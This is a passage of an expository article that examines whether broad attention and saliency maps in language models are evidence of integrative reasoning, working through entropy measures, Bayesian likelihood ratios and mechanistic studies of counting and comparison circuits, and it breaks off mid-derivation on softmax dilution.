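# Diffuse attention and saliency as evidence of integrative reasoning in language models

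## Attention maps, saliency maps and the claim about breadth

A large language model predicts what comes next in a text. Researchers commonly use two kinds of map to find out which parts of the text a prediction drew on. An attention map shows weights that the model computes and uses as it runs. A saliency map shows scores that an analyst computes afterwards to estimate how much each piece of the input influenced the output. Either map can be narrow, with almost all of the weight or score on one or two words, or broad (also called diffuse), with it spread across many.

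An attention or saliency map that covers the whole question suggests that the model takes all of it into account. Some researchers infer from such maps that the model is combining or comparing pieces of information, while others read the same spread as confusion or noise. Whether either inference is sound depends on what the numbers in the map measure and what else could have spread them evenly.

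### What an attention head computes

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and partly through a small network that works on each position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token it could produce next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

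The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. To update the current token, a head computes a query vector $q$ from it. From each token $j$ up to and including the current one, the head computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Matrices learned in training produce all three. The head then scores each token by how well its key matches the query, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights:

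$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, $a_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$, and $o$ is the head's output. In *When Context Misleads*, a study of Dutch language models, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite an analogy with human memory in which the query is a retrieval cue and the values are the stored items.

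The middle formula is the softmax again. Its weights always add up to 1, so a token on the map can gain weight only if others lose it. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. With four tokens, one that scores about 4.6 higher than each of the others gets a weight of 0.97, and the others get 0.01 each. Four equal scores give weights of 0.25 each, whether the tokens all match the query well or all match it badly.

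An attention map in this strict sense belongs to one head, in one layer, at one position. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads computes 1,152 of them for every token. A published heat map nearly always shows a selection or an average of these maps.

### Saliency scores

An attention weight is a quantity inside the model. It may matter a great deal to the output or hardly at all, but there is no doubt about its value. A saliency score is an estimate made from outside. The analyst chooses an output $f$, often the logit or log-probability of a particular answer, and a method for judging how $f$ depends on each token. Two methods can give two different maps of the same prediction. Four scores are in common use:

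- The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the token's vector $x_i$ changes slightly: $\partial f / \partial x_i$.
- Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the vector itself, as a rough estimate of what the token adds compared with a vector of zeros: $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$.
- Attention times gradient multiplies an attention weight by the output's sensitivity to that weight, so that a large weight with no effect on the answer scores near zero: $a_i \cdot \partial f / \partial a_i$.
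- Removal deletes or replaces the token and records the change in the output: $f(X) - f(X_{\setminus i})$, where $X$ is the full input and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$.

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe how Captum, Meta's open-source library of such methods, implements the gradient and removal scores. They also define a more elaborate relative, integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral baseline input $B$, moves in small steps to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

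$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(B + \alpha (X - B)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each of these methods requires the analyst to make choices. A gradient has one component for every number in the token's vector, so the analyst must choose how to combine thousands of components into one score. Removing part of the input requires choosing what to put in its place. Miglani and colleagues recommend a natural substitute, such as replacing one city's name with another, because a sentence with a gap may be unlike anything in the model's training data. They also acknowledge that removing features one at a time may miss effects that depend on several features together, a limitation that bears directly on integration.

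### Measuring how broad a map is

The usual measure of breadth is attention entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \log a_j$$

The entropy of the weights, $H$, is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log N$, when all $N$ tokens have the same weight. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, $H / \log N$, which runs from 0 to 1. The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is the effective number of tokens, which is the number of evenly weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

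If the attention weights on four tokens are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large weight contributes $0.97 \times 0.030$, or about 0.030, to the entropy, and each small one contributes $0.01 \times 4.605$, or about 0.046. The total is 0.168 nats (the unit for entropy in natural logarithms), and the maximum for four tokens is 1.386.

| Measure | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
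| Attention entropy (nats) | 0.168 | 1.386 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.121 | 1 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1.18 | 4 |
| Weight of the top token | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0 |

More than four fifths of the narrow map's entropy comes from the three tokens that together hold 3% of the weight. In a context of thousands of tokens, a long tail of tiny weights can make a head look broad even though a handful of tokens get most of the weight.

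The three entropy measures suit different purposes. Raw entropy tends to grow with the length of the text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, normalise for that reason, since otherwise later tokens would tend to count as broader simply because more text precedes them. Normalised entropy has its own drawback, which *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) points out for image models: the values crowd towards 1. A head that gives equal weight to 500 tokens out of 1,000 and none to the rest has a normalised entropy of 0.90, which sounds nearly uniform although the head ignores half the text. The effective number for the same head is 500. (It is only an equivalent. An effective number of 500 does not mean that exactly 500 tokens have equal weight.)

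The effective number also shows how large a difference in entropy is. *S³* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared four variants of one 4-billion-parameter model and found mean entropies between 0.861 and 0.886 nats in the last four layers. Three of the variants ranked in the same order on all seven sets of problems, so the difference is probably real. In effective numbers, the range is 2.37 to 2.43 tokens.

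Researchers also use top-k mass, the share of the total held by the $k$ largest scores. The Gini coefficient is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 as everything moves to one item. *LoopVL* (2026) uses it alongside normalised entropy, and *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it instead of entropy because it always falls between 0 and 1. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values stand out, to find heads that narrow attention onto particular sentences. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures the distance of a head's weights from a uniform spread, which equals $\log N - H$. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) sets out Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Higher orders discount small weights, and ordinary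 entropy is the case where the order approaches 1.

Measurements from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Takmaz and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, leave out each token's attention to itself and rescale the remaining weights. Li and colleagues use one middle layer, while Ma and colleagues use the last four. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares model types whose maximum entropies differ because one type spreads its attention over the whole prompt and another over only part of it.

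How the heads are combined matters most. Li and colleagues average the weights of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy. Suppose a layer has four heads, each with 0.97 of its weight on a different one of four tokens. Each head has an entropy of 0.168, but the averaged map has 0.25 on each token and the maximum entropy of 1.386. Computing the entropy of each head first and then averaging would give 0.168. Both figures are correct but describe different things, since a layer can draw on many tokens even when each of its heads draws mostly on one.

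Saliency scores can be negative and do not add up to 1, so an analyst has to choose how to convert them to shares, and the measured breadth depends on that choice as well as on the model. In one example from Miglani and colleagues, a model continues a sentence about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, with a list of his likely interests. They scored five features of the prompt by Shapley values, a refinement of removal that averages a feature's effect over many orders of adding the features. For "golfing" all five scores were positive: 1.08 for the city, 0.76 for the occupation, 0.61 for the state, 0.47 for the name and 0.22 for the pronoun. Dividing each score by the total gives an effective number of 4.5 out of 5, a very broad map. For "cooking" only the occupation had a positive score, at 0.03, and the other four were negative. The effective number is 1 if only positive scores count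 and 4.2 if the signs are ignored. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses two conventions in a single analysis of attribution scores, applying a softmax to compute entropy and dividing by the positive total to compute top-k mass.

All of these measures are easy to overinterpret. Entropy depends on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens hold them. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) therefore warns that low entropy does not establish that the tokens with high weight are relevant. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* notes that low entropy does not imply better performance either. Attention entropy also does not measure the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Li and colleagues compared the two over 97,995 tokens and found a weak negative correlation (−0.19). A model can be confident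 or unsure about a word whether its attention is broad or narrow.

### The claim, and three things it could mean

The claim is that a broad map is evidence of integration, meaning that the output depends on several separate pieces of information. There are at least three kinds of integration, and they appear differently in a map.

In accumulation, separate contributions add up, as in counting the letter "r" in a word or judging a film review in which every favourable adjective pushes the verdict a little further towards "positive". In comparison, the output depends on a difference or an order, such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two events came first. In conjunction, one piece of information matters only if another is present. For example, "The key is in the blue box" helps to locate the key only when combined with a sentence about where the blue box is.

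Conjunction is closest to what most people mean by reasoning, but a map of single-token scores cannot distinguish it from accumulation. Suppose two facts each raise the logit of the right answer by 1, and together raise it by 2. Removing either one lowers the logit by 1. Now suppose neither fact has any effect alone, but together they raise the logit by 1. Removing either one again lowers it by 1. The two saliency maps are identical, with a score of 1 on each fact, although only the second model needs the facts in combination. The cases differ in their interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Calculating the interaction also requires measuring the output with both facts missing.

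There is still a respectable argument for the claim, and for attention it follows from the formula. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If one token has 0.97 of the weight, the sum is usually close to a copy of that token's value vector. To mix information from ten tokens in a single step, a head has to give all ten a substantial weight. Breadth is therefore close to a necessary condition for mixing by one head in one step.

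Mixing the value vectors of many tokens in one attention head is neither sufficient nor necessary for integration. The mixed vector may have no effect on the answer, because later layers may not use it. The value vectors may also all carry much the same information, or nothing useful. Integration can happen without broad attention when several narrow heads each fetch one fact and the rest of the layer combines them. A narrow head can also fetch a combination that already exists. By the middle of the stack, the vector at a word's position contains information from the words before it, so a weight of 0.97 on one token may bring in the content of a whole sentence.

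The argument has a better starting point with saliency, because a saliency score is meant to estimate influence on the output, and integration is defined in terms of that influence. If five tokens actually influence an answer, the answer depends on all five, at least in a weak sense. The doubts are about whether the scores are accurate and what kind of dependence they reflect. The inference from breadth can therefore fail for attention and hold for saliency on the same prediction, or the other way round.

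### Published readings

Researchers have not settled on what broad attention means. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) write that high attention entropy "indicates broad contextual integration", but in three of the four models they tested, entropy tended to be lower in the layers where features linked to reasoning were most active. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) finds higher entropy while a model reasons than while it states its answer, and connects this with keeping several lines of thought open and integrating dispersed information.

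Ma and colleagues take the opposite view. Following earlier work that treats attention entropy as a proxy for cognitive load, they write that diffuse attention "imposes higher extraneous load" and so requires longer reasoning. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* describes a uniform spread as a state of maximal uncertainty. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), attention is more diffuse on problems that fewer models solve. In *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025), the accuracy of models that answer questions about images falls from about 76% to 65% as attention entropy rises.

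Some researchers do not commit to one interpretation of diffuse attention. Takmaz and colleagues note that it can indicate interference between competing memories, but that a model may also need it to gather enough context. Li and colleagues call entropy a "support diagnostic", a description of how many positions a token draws on, and explicitly refuse to treat it as a measure of difficulty or importance.

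These readings conflict less than they seem to, because questions that require several pieces of information are often harder than questions that require one. If a model spreads its attention more widely on such questions and also fails them more often, breadth will correlate with both integration and error. A correlation between entropy and wrong answers therefore does not show that the model failed to integrate, since it can combine several facts and still answer incorrectly. A model can also answer correctly without integrating anything, by relying on one informative word.

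### How much a broad map should change one's mind

What matters for the inference is a comparison of two rates: how often maps are broad when the model is integrating, and how often they are broad when it is not. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says that the odds of integration after seeing a broad map equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. With $I$ for integration and $B$ for a broad map:

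$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)}$$

A broad map can be weak evidence of integration even when most integrative predictions produce one. In a hypothetical set of 100 predictions, 50 are integrative. Maps are broad for 40 of the integrative predictions (80%) and 30 of the others (60%). Of the 70 predictions with broad maps, 40 are integrative, so seeing a broad map raises the probability of integration only from 50% to 57%. A researcher who studied only the integrative predictions would find broad maps in 80% of them and might well conclude that breadth proves integration.

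If maps are still broad in 80% of integrative cases but in only 20% of non-integrative ones, a broad map raises the probability of integration from 50% to 80%. If only 5% of non-integrative cases have broad maps, the probability rises to 94%. If 80% do, a broad map is not evidence either way, and if more than 80% do, it is slight evidence against integration. With the original figures, a narrow map is more informative than a broad one because only 10 of the 30 narrow cases are integrative, which lowers the probability from 50% to 33%.

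Both rates vary with the threshold for calling a map broad, the choice of heads and layers, and the mix of tasks. Attention and saliency maps have separate pairs of rates because different processes flatten them. A broad map on a task that plainly requires integration is evidence about the first rate only. Estimating the second requires measuring how often maps are broad when the model is not integrating.

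Attention can become broader when a model is damaged. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports an effective support of 11.4 tokens in an intact language model. Pruning 70% of the heads by setting their weights to zero raised the figure to about 51. A zeroed head gives every token the same score, so its attention weights are nearly uniform. By the usual measures, it is as broad as a head can be, but it cannot distinguish one token from another.

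## What adding, comparing and selecting look like in a map

A working head can spread its attention as evenly as a pruned one, because some calculations work best with an even spread.

### What even attention can compute

Suppose a text lists eight votes for A or B. An attention head gives each vote a weight of 1/8, and its value vectors are single numbers, +1 for every A and −1 for every B. With five As and three Bs, the output is

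$$o = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} v_j = \frac{5-3}{8} = 0.25$$

A positive output means A has more votes, and a negative output means B has more. The head has compared two totals in a single step, and the result depends on every vote, so if one A became a B, the output would fall to zero. This is the best theoretical case for treating broad attention as a sign of integration. A head with uneven attention would compare the totals less accurately because it would give some votes more weight than others.

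If all eight values are zero, however, the output is zero whatever the votes, and if all eight are +1, the output is always 1. The map stays the same in both cases because the attention weights depend only on the queries and keys. To find out which of these heads produced the map, a researcher has to look at the value vectors, or change a vote and see whether the output changes.

The vote-counting head is a simple case of a general result. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. A "select" instruction marks the tokens that each position attends to, and an "aggregate" instruction averages their values. If every token is selected, and each "a" has a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0, the average is the fraction of the text that is "a". Subtracting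 the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets gives zero when a text has equal numbers of both. Fractions are enough to compare two counts in the same text because they have the same denominator. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) likewise notes that evenly spread attention is well suited to counting.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) describe how to build such a head by setting the query and key matrices to zero, which makes all the scores equal. They also tested whether models learn to find a majority in practice. Small transformers did, and some trained on lists of 8 to 32 symbols still succeeded on lists of 256. But none of five pretrained language models could do it reliably for 128 symbols when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. So a broad head can compare two totals, but that is only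 weak evidence that the broad heads in a given language model do so.

### Counting with broad and narrower attention

Counting is harder than taking a majority vote, because a vote needs only proportions and an average discards the length of the text. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of "10" and "1100". Half of the digits are ones in both, so a transformer with no information about position or order represents them identically. RASP programs solve this by recovering the length first. If the first position has a value of 1 and every other position has 0, a head that attends evenly to all $N$ positions returns $1/N$, and a later step inverts it to get $N$.

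*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways to count how often the last token of a text occurs. In one of its examples, the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the answer is 4.

The first method gives each type of token its own dimension and spreads attention evenly. The averaged vector is a histogram of the text, with 4/9 for "a", 2/9 each for "b" and "c", and 1/9 for "d". The feed-forward layer, the small network at each position, reads the entry for "a" and converts it to a count if the text's length is available. In the second method, which Yehudai and colleagues call CountAttend, the head attends only to tokens identical to the last one. Each of the four copies of "a" gets a weight of 0.25, and the feed-forward layer inverts that number to get 4.

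Both methods give the same answer, but the effective number of tokens is nine for the first and four for the second. With CountAttend, the effective number equals the count, so the map becomes broader when the letter occurs more often, although the calculation is the same.

The histogram needs at least as many dimensions as there are types of token. A language model usually has far more types than dimensions, so the types overlap and interfere with each other. Yehudai and colleagues prove that with at least twice as many types as dimensions, some texts produce errors that grow at least as fast as the square root of the text's length. CountAttend works with fewer dimensions, but it needs a feed-forward layer whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text. When the researchers trained small transformers to count, errors rose as the vocabulary outgrew the dimension, and larger models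 delayed the rise but did not prevent it.

Attention may have gathered the evidence even when a model gives the wrong count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers could recover a count from inside a model that then wrote the wrong number.

Uniform attention can also serve a task that looks like pure comparison. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that needs two layers to sort tokens into order. When they trained transformers with only one layer, average accuracy was still 99.0%, against 99.8% with two. The single-layer models had fairly uniform attention, apparently because they had learned a shortcut. With a limited alphabet, a model can count how often each token occurs and then write the tokens out in alphabetical order, without comparing the items in the list. The broad attention did reflect integration, but it came from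 accumulating counts, so it would be wrong to read it as a sign that the model was comparing items.

A model with only even attention is severely handicapped on tasks that require looking something up. Altabaa and colleagues constructed retrieval tasks of increasing size $m$. One ordinary attention head can solve them with a width proportional to $m$, but a transformer of fixed depth and precision with only even attention needs a width that grows exponentially with $m$. They found the same gap when they trained both designs on these tasks.

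Some tasks combine counting with selection. To find how often the most frequent token occurs, a model has to count every token type and take the largest count. Yehudai and colleagues describe a two-layer design in which the first layer counts and the second attends directly to the largest count. If the first layer uses the histogram method, its attention map is as broad as possible, while the second layer, which compares the counts, has a narrow one. In another of their designs, the feed-forward layer finds the largest count through pairwise comparisons, which do not appear in any attention map.

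### Gradient maps of four simple functions

Gradients have a similar problem with comparisons. Suppose a model's output depends on two numbers, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. The table shows the gradient for four possible functions and the effective number of inputs, calculated from the absolute values of the gradient's entries divided by their sum.

| Function | Output | Gradient for (a, b) | Effective number of inputs | Gradient times input |
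| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum, $a + b$ | 5 | (1, 1) | 2 | (3, 2) |
| Difference, $a - b$ | 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | (3, −2) |
| Maximum, $\max(a, b)$ | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) |
| Product, $ab$ | 6 | (2, 3) | 1.96 | (6, 6) |

The sum and the difference have the same gradient map once the signs are removed, although the sum accumulates the two numbers and the difference compares them. The product is a simple form of conjunction, since it is zero if either number is zero, and its map is almost as broad as theirs.

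The maximum is a comparison too, because finding it means establishing which number is larger. Yet its gradient map is as narrow as a map can be. Rewriting the function shows why:

$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

At these values, the first term has a gradient of (0.5, 0.5) and the second has (0.5, −0.5). Each term alone would produce a perfectly broad map, but adding them cancels the two contributions from $b$.

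Removing $b$ instead of taking a gradient also shows no effect from $b$, since the output stays at 3. The dependence on $b$ appears only when $b$ exceeds $a$. At $b = 4$, the output is 4 and the gradient is (0, 1). The comparison is visible only in the change between the two maps.

Keeping the sign distinguishes the difference from the sum by showing that $b$ pushes the output down in the difference. For a language model, this requires an output that compares the alternatives, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, and a signed score for each token, such as gradient times input. The length of the gradient vector loses the sign.

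Opposite signs suggest a comparison but don't establish one. In a mixed film review, "superb" can make the verdict more positive and "dull" can make it more negative even if the model is only adding up scores. The formula $a - b$ is itself a sum with one negative term, and its inputs don't interact, so even a test for interactions would not distinguish it from ordinary addition. It is a comparison because the two numbers measure the same thing and the output depends on which is greater.

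Researchers use unsigned scores on questions where a model might be comparing options. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, studied why models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". They asked Llama 2 models multiple-choice questions about matching names to descriptions, and scored each token by attention times gradient. Their formula adds the scores from all the heads in a layer, then takes the absolute value. Names scored higher than descriptions in the middle and later layers. When a question contained several names or descriptions, they used the highest score in each group. Averaging the scores in each group gave a similar but weaker contrast between names and descriptions, which they suggest may reflect the model's ability to attend to several options at once.

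A model comparing several options would naturally attend to them, but a model that checked each option separately could have the same map. Taking the absolute value hides whether an option counts for or against the chosen answer. If the contributions are summed across heads before the absolute value is taken, +0.3 from one head and −0.3 from another cancel, and the option appears to play no part.

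### Comparison by competition for attention

Selecting the maximum can also narrow an attention map, because softmax weights sum to one and more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If a head scores each number by its size, the largest number gets the most weight and the head passes on its value. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) finds this arrangement in a small transformer trained to output the largest token in a list. A token's score rises with its size, almost regardless of which token attends to it, and the head copies whatever it attends to.

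*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) studies a one-layer model that reports the largest number so far at each point in a list of 100. The model could tell apart 1,000 numbers and was right more than 99.9% of the time. Larger numbers generally had longer vectors, which gave them higher attention scores.

With only two numbers in the list, the weight on the larger one depends on the gap $\Delta$ between their attention scores:

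$$a_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

A gap of 4 gives the larger number a weight of 0.98, and a gap of 0.5 gives it 0.62, so the map broadens as the gap shrinks. In this kind of head, a broad map means that neither item has been clearly selected. The model often still gave the right answer, even when the larger number had less than half of the weight, because the next step could identify it from the mixture.

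Hindupur and colleagues also showed that the model uses different parts of a number's vector to compare it and to name it. They replaced one part of a vector with the corresponding part from a larger number's vector. When they replaced the part that encodes order, the model almost never changed which number it named, but at 40% of the relevant positions it kept selecting the original number after a bigger one had appeared. Replacing the rest of the vector made the model name the new number at 92% of positions but had little effect on when it selected that token. An attention map shows only the result of the comparison, which is the token that receives the weight.

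### Comparison after a narrow head has copied one item

A model can also compare two items without making them compete for attention. One head puts all its weight on the first item, which produces a single bright spot in the attention map, and copies that item to the position of the second. The vector there now contains both items, and the feed-forward layer can calculate which is larger. A unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$ and outputs zero if the result is negative will be active only when the first item is larger.

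An early example is a circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises this circuit, which Hanna and colleagues described in 2023. They gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any number above 32 would sensibly complete. Certain heads consistently focus on the last two digits of the first year, here "32", and carry their value to the end of the sentence. Four feed-forward layers then raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the important heads into smaller parts and finds that several of these parts also attend strongly to the year.

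Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues traced the process in more detail in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers of 28 heads. They asked it for the maximum of two two-digit numbers, using 2,000 ordered pairs. One head in layer 14 attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies it to the position of the second. The vector at that position then encodes the two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions, so each pair corresponds to a point on a plane.

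Twelve units in the feed-forward layers do much of the comparing. Six of them, in layer 14, respond to limited ranges of numbers or compare the two numbers within a limited range. The other six, in layer 15, combine those partial results into a comparison that holds for the whole range.

The evidence for this account comes from patching, or copying internal values from one run of the model into another. When Hindupur and colleagues patched values from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The patch had carried over the result of the comparison, that the first number was larger, and not the number 60. Patching the plane changed the model's answers, but much less often when they held the twelve units fixed.

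When the prompt contains three numbers, the model records at the second and third whether each is the largest so far. At the end of the prompt, a head attends to the position of the largest number. A heat map of that head would therefore show attention to only one number, even though the model had already compared all three.

These experiments show that changing the components can change the answer. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show the components are necessary, since the model may have other ways to reach the same result. The numbers in each pair were at least ten apart and began with different digits, so harder comparisons might work differently.

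A typical attention map might nevertheless reveal little of this circuit. The head that carries the first number is one of 784 in the model, and averaging them all would nearly erase its contribution. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a letter-counting experiment, uses a small set of selected heads for the same reason. Because circuits of this kind integrate information without broad attention, a narrow map is weaker evidence against integration than it might seem.

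### Ranking numbers and finding rules

Comparing several items may involve a broad stage followed by a narrow one. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GPT-2 to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers, with a separate model for each $k$ from 1 to 8. Accuracy ranged from 99.6% for the smallest number to 91.3% for the eighth smallest. On average, the lower layers attended to the $k$ smallest numbers and the upper layers to the answer. For the eighth smallest, attention thus covered about half the list before narrowing to one number.

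Hou and colleagues then removed heads to see which ones mattered. They averaged each head's attention over many lists, once by the size rank of the numbers and once by their position in the list, and calculated the entropy of each average. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most consistently on particular size ranks greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% that focused most consistently on particular positions made little difference. For the task of finding the smallest number, accuracy remained high even after they had removed 90% of the heads, starting with those most focused on position.

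This result is about what heads select for, not how narrow their attention is. A head that always puts all its weight on the first number in the list has the narrowest possible map in every example. But the first number can have any rank, so the head's attention averaged by rank is even, and its entropy on that measure is high. The heads that mattered selected for a property relevant to the task, and heads with equally narrow maps were dispensable when they selected for something irrelevant. The experiment used a small model trained for a single task, and Hou and colleagues did not separately remove the heads with the most even attention.

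Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found selective heads in a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, which had no special training for their task, and reported them in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. For an ABA pattern, the prompt might contain "lamp, river, lamp", then "stone, cloud, stone", then "paper, green", and the correct next word would be "paper". An ABB pattern repeats the second word instead. Yang and colleagues chose the words at random so that the model could not rely on familiar associations, and it was right 95% of the time.

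They identified three groups of heads that work in sequence:

- In early layers, heads at the third word of each complete example attend to the earlier word that matches it. This is a comparison for sameness, and its result is information about which role the word plays in the pattern.
- In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of both complete examples, and predict which role comes next.
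- In later layers, heads attend to the word in the unfinished example that has that role, and retrieve it.

When Yang and colleagues removed the heads with the strongest measured effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the weakest heads from the same layers, it fell to zero only after nearly all the heads were gone. The stages were not completely separate, because the outputs of the first two groups still contained some information about the particular words.

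Only the middle group has to divide its attention, and even then between just two words, one from each example. The early heads compare by matching query to key, so a successful comparison puts the weight on a single word. That weight moves from the first word to the second when the pattern changes from ABA to ABB, which identifies the heads' function but would not show up in measures of breadth.

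Yang and colleagues averaged their attention maps over prompts that the model answered correctly, so the maps show only what attention looks like when this mechanism succeeds.

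## How attention spreads without integrating anything

Attention maps can also be broad in unpruned models that aren't combining any information. Averaging several heads can produce a broader map than any single head has, and a long text can flatten the attention of a head that still scores the right token highest. When a head has no useful information to retrieve, it must still assign its attention weight to some tokens. Where tokens have similar value vectors, a broad map and a narrow one can give the same output.

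### Averaging heads that disagree

As the earlier example with four heads showed, the average of several narrow maps can be perfectly even. With eight heads, each putting all its weight on a different one of eight tokens, the entropy is zero for every head but $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats, for the average. All of that entropy comes from disagreement between the heads. For $K$ heads with weights $a^{(h)}$ and an average map $\bar a$,

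$$H(\bar a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h} H\big(a^{(h)}\big) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h}\sum_j a^{(h)}_j \log\frac{a^{(h)}_j}{\bar a_j}$$

The first term is the average entropy of the heads. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the heads' maps are from their average. It is zero if all the heads have the same map, and it cannot exceed $\log K$. In the example, each head puts a weight of 1 on a token whose average weight is only 1/8, so each head diverges from the average by $\log 8$.

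Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. The effective number of tokens in the averaged map equals the effective number for a typical head multiplied by a factor for disagreement. Very different layers can therefore have the same averaged map:

| Eight heads, eight tokens | Average entropy of the heads | Disagreement | Entropy of the averaged map | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
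| Each head on a different token | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1 × 8 |
| Four heads even over the first half, four over the second | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 4 × 2 |
| Every head even over all eight tokens | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 | 8 × 1 |

*Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) proves that averaging attention heads inflates entropy, and that the averaged map covers every token that any head attends to. Averaging over prompts inflates entropy for the same reason. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, warns that averaging maps across examples before computing entropy systematically overestimates it.

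Researchers still often average the heads first, as Li and colleagues did when they sorted tokens into types by breadth. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), a study of fairness in language models, averages the heads of each layer and then applies a second softmax. This softmax can flatten a map far more than the averaging does, because its inputs lie between 0 and 1 and so no token can get more than 2.72 times the weight of another. In a 20-token sentence, a map with all its weight on one token ends up with 0.125 on that token and 0.046 on each of the others, a normalised entropy of 0.99.

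A broad averaged map can still reflect a layer that gathers information from several tokens. The layer in the first row of the table gathers it from eight, though no head in it blends anything. But even this weaker reading assumes that every head matters. An average gives a head that always attends to the nearest comma the same weight as one that retrieves a fact, and both add to the disagreement among heads. In the ranking experiment by Hou and colleagues, 40% of the heads focused so consistently on fixed positions that removing them made little difference.

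A researcher can detect breadth that comes from averaging by computing the entropy of each head on each prompt first, then separately reporting how much attention differs across heads and prompts. If these differences account for most of the breadth, the next step is to remove heads and see which of the tokens they attend to affect the answer.

### Dilution in long texts

Softmax gives every token a share of the weight, so each extra token takes a little from the rest. Suppose one token scores 5 higher than all the others, which are tied. Since $e^5$ is about 148, its weight among $N$ tokens is

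$$a = \frac{148}{148 + (N-1)}$$

If an attention head scores one token 5 logits above the others, which all score equally, that token receives 60% of the attention among 100 tokens and 1.5% among 10,000. The effective number of tokens (the exponential of the entropy) rises from 12 to about 9,400, although the difference in scores is the same. Dividing the entropy by its maximum doesn't correct for this, because the normalised entropy also rises, from 0.55 to 0.99.

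Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no ordinary softmax head can escape this effect indefinitely. Assume that a head's scores always lie between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$, however long the text, and call the difference $\delta$. The numerator of the softmax is then at most $e^M$, and the denominator, a sum of $N$ terms, is at least $N e^m$. Applying the same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit as well:

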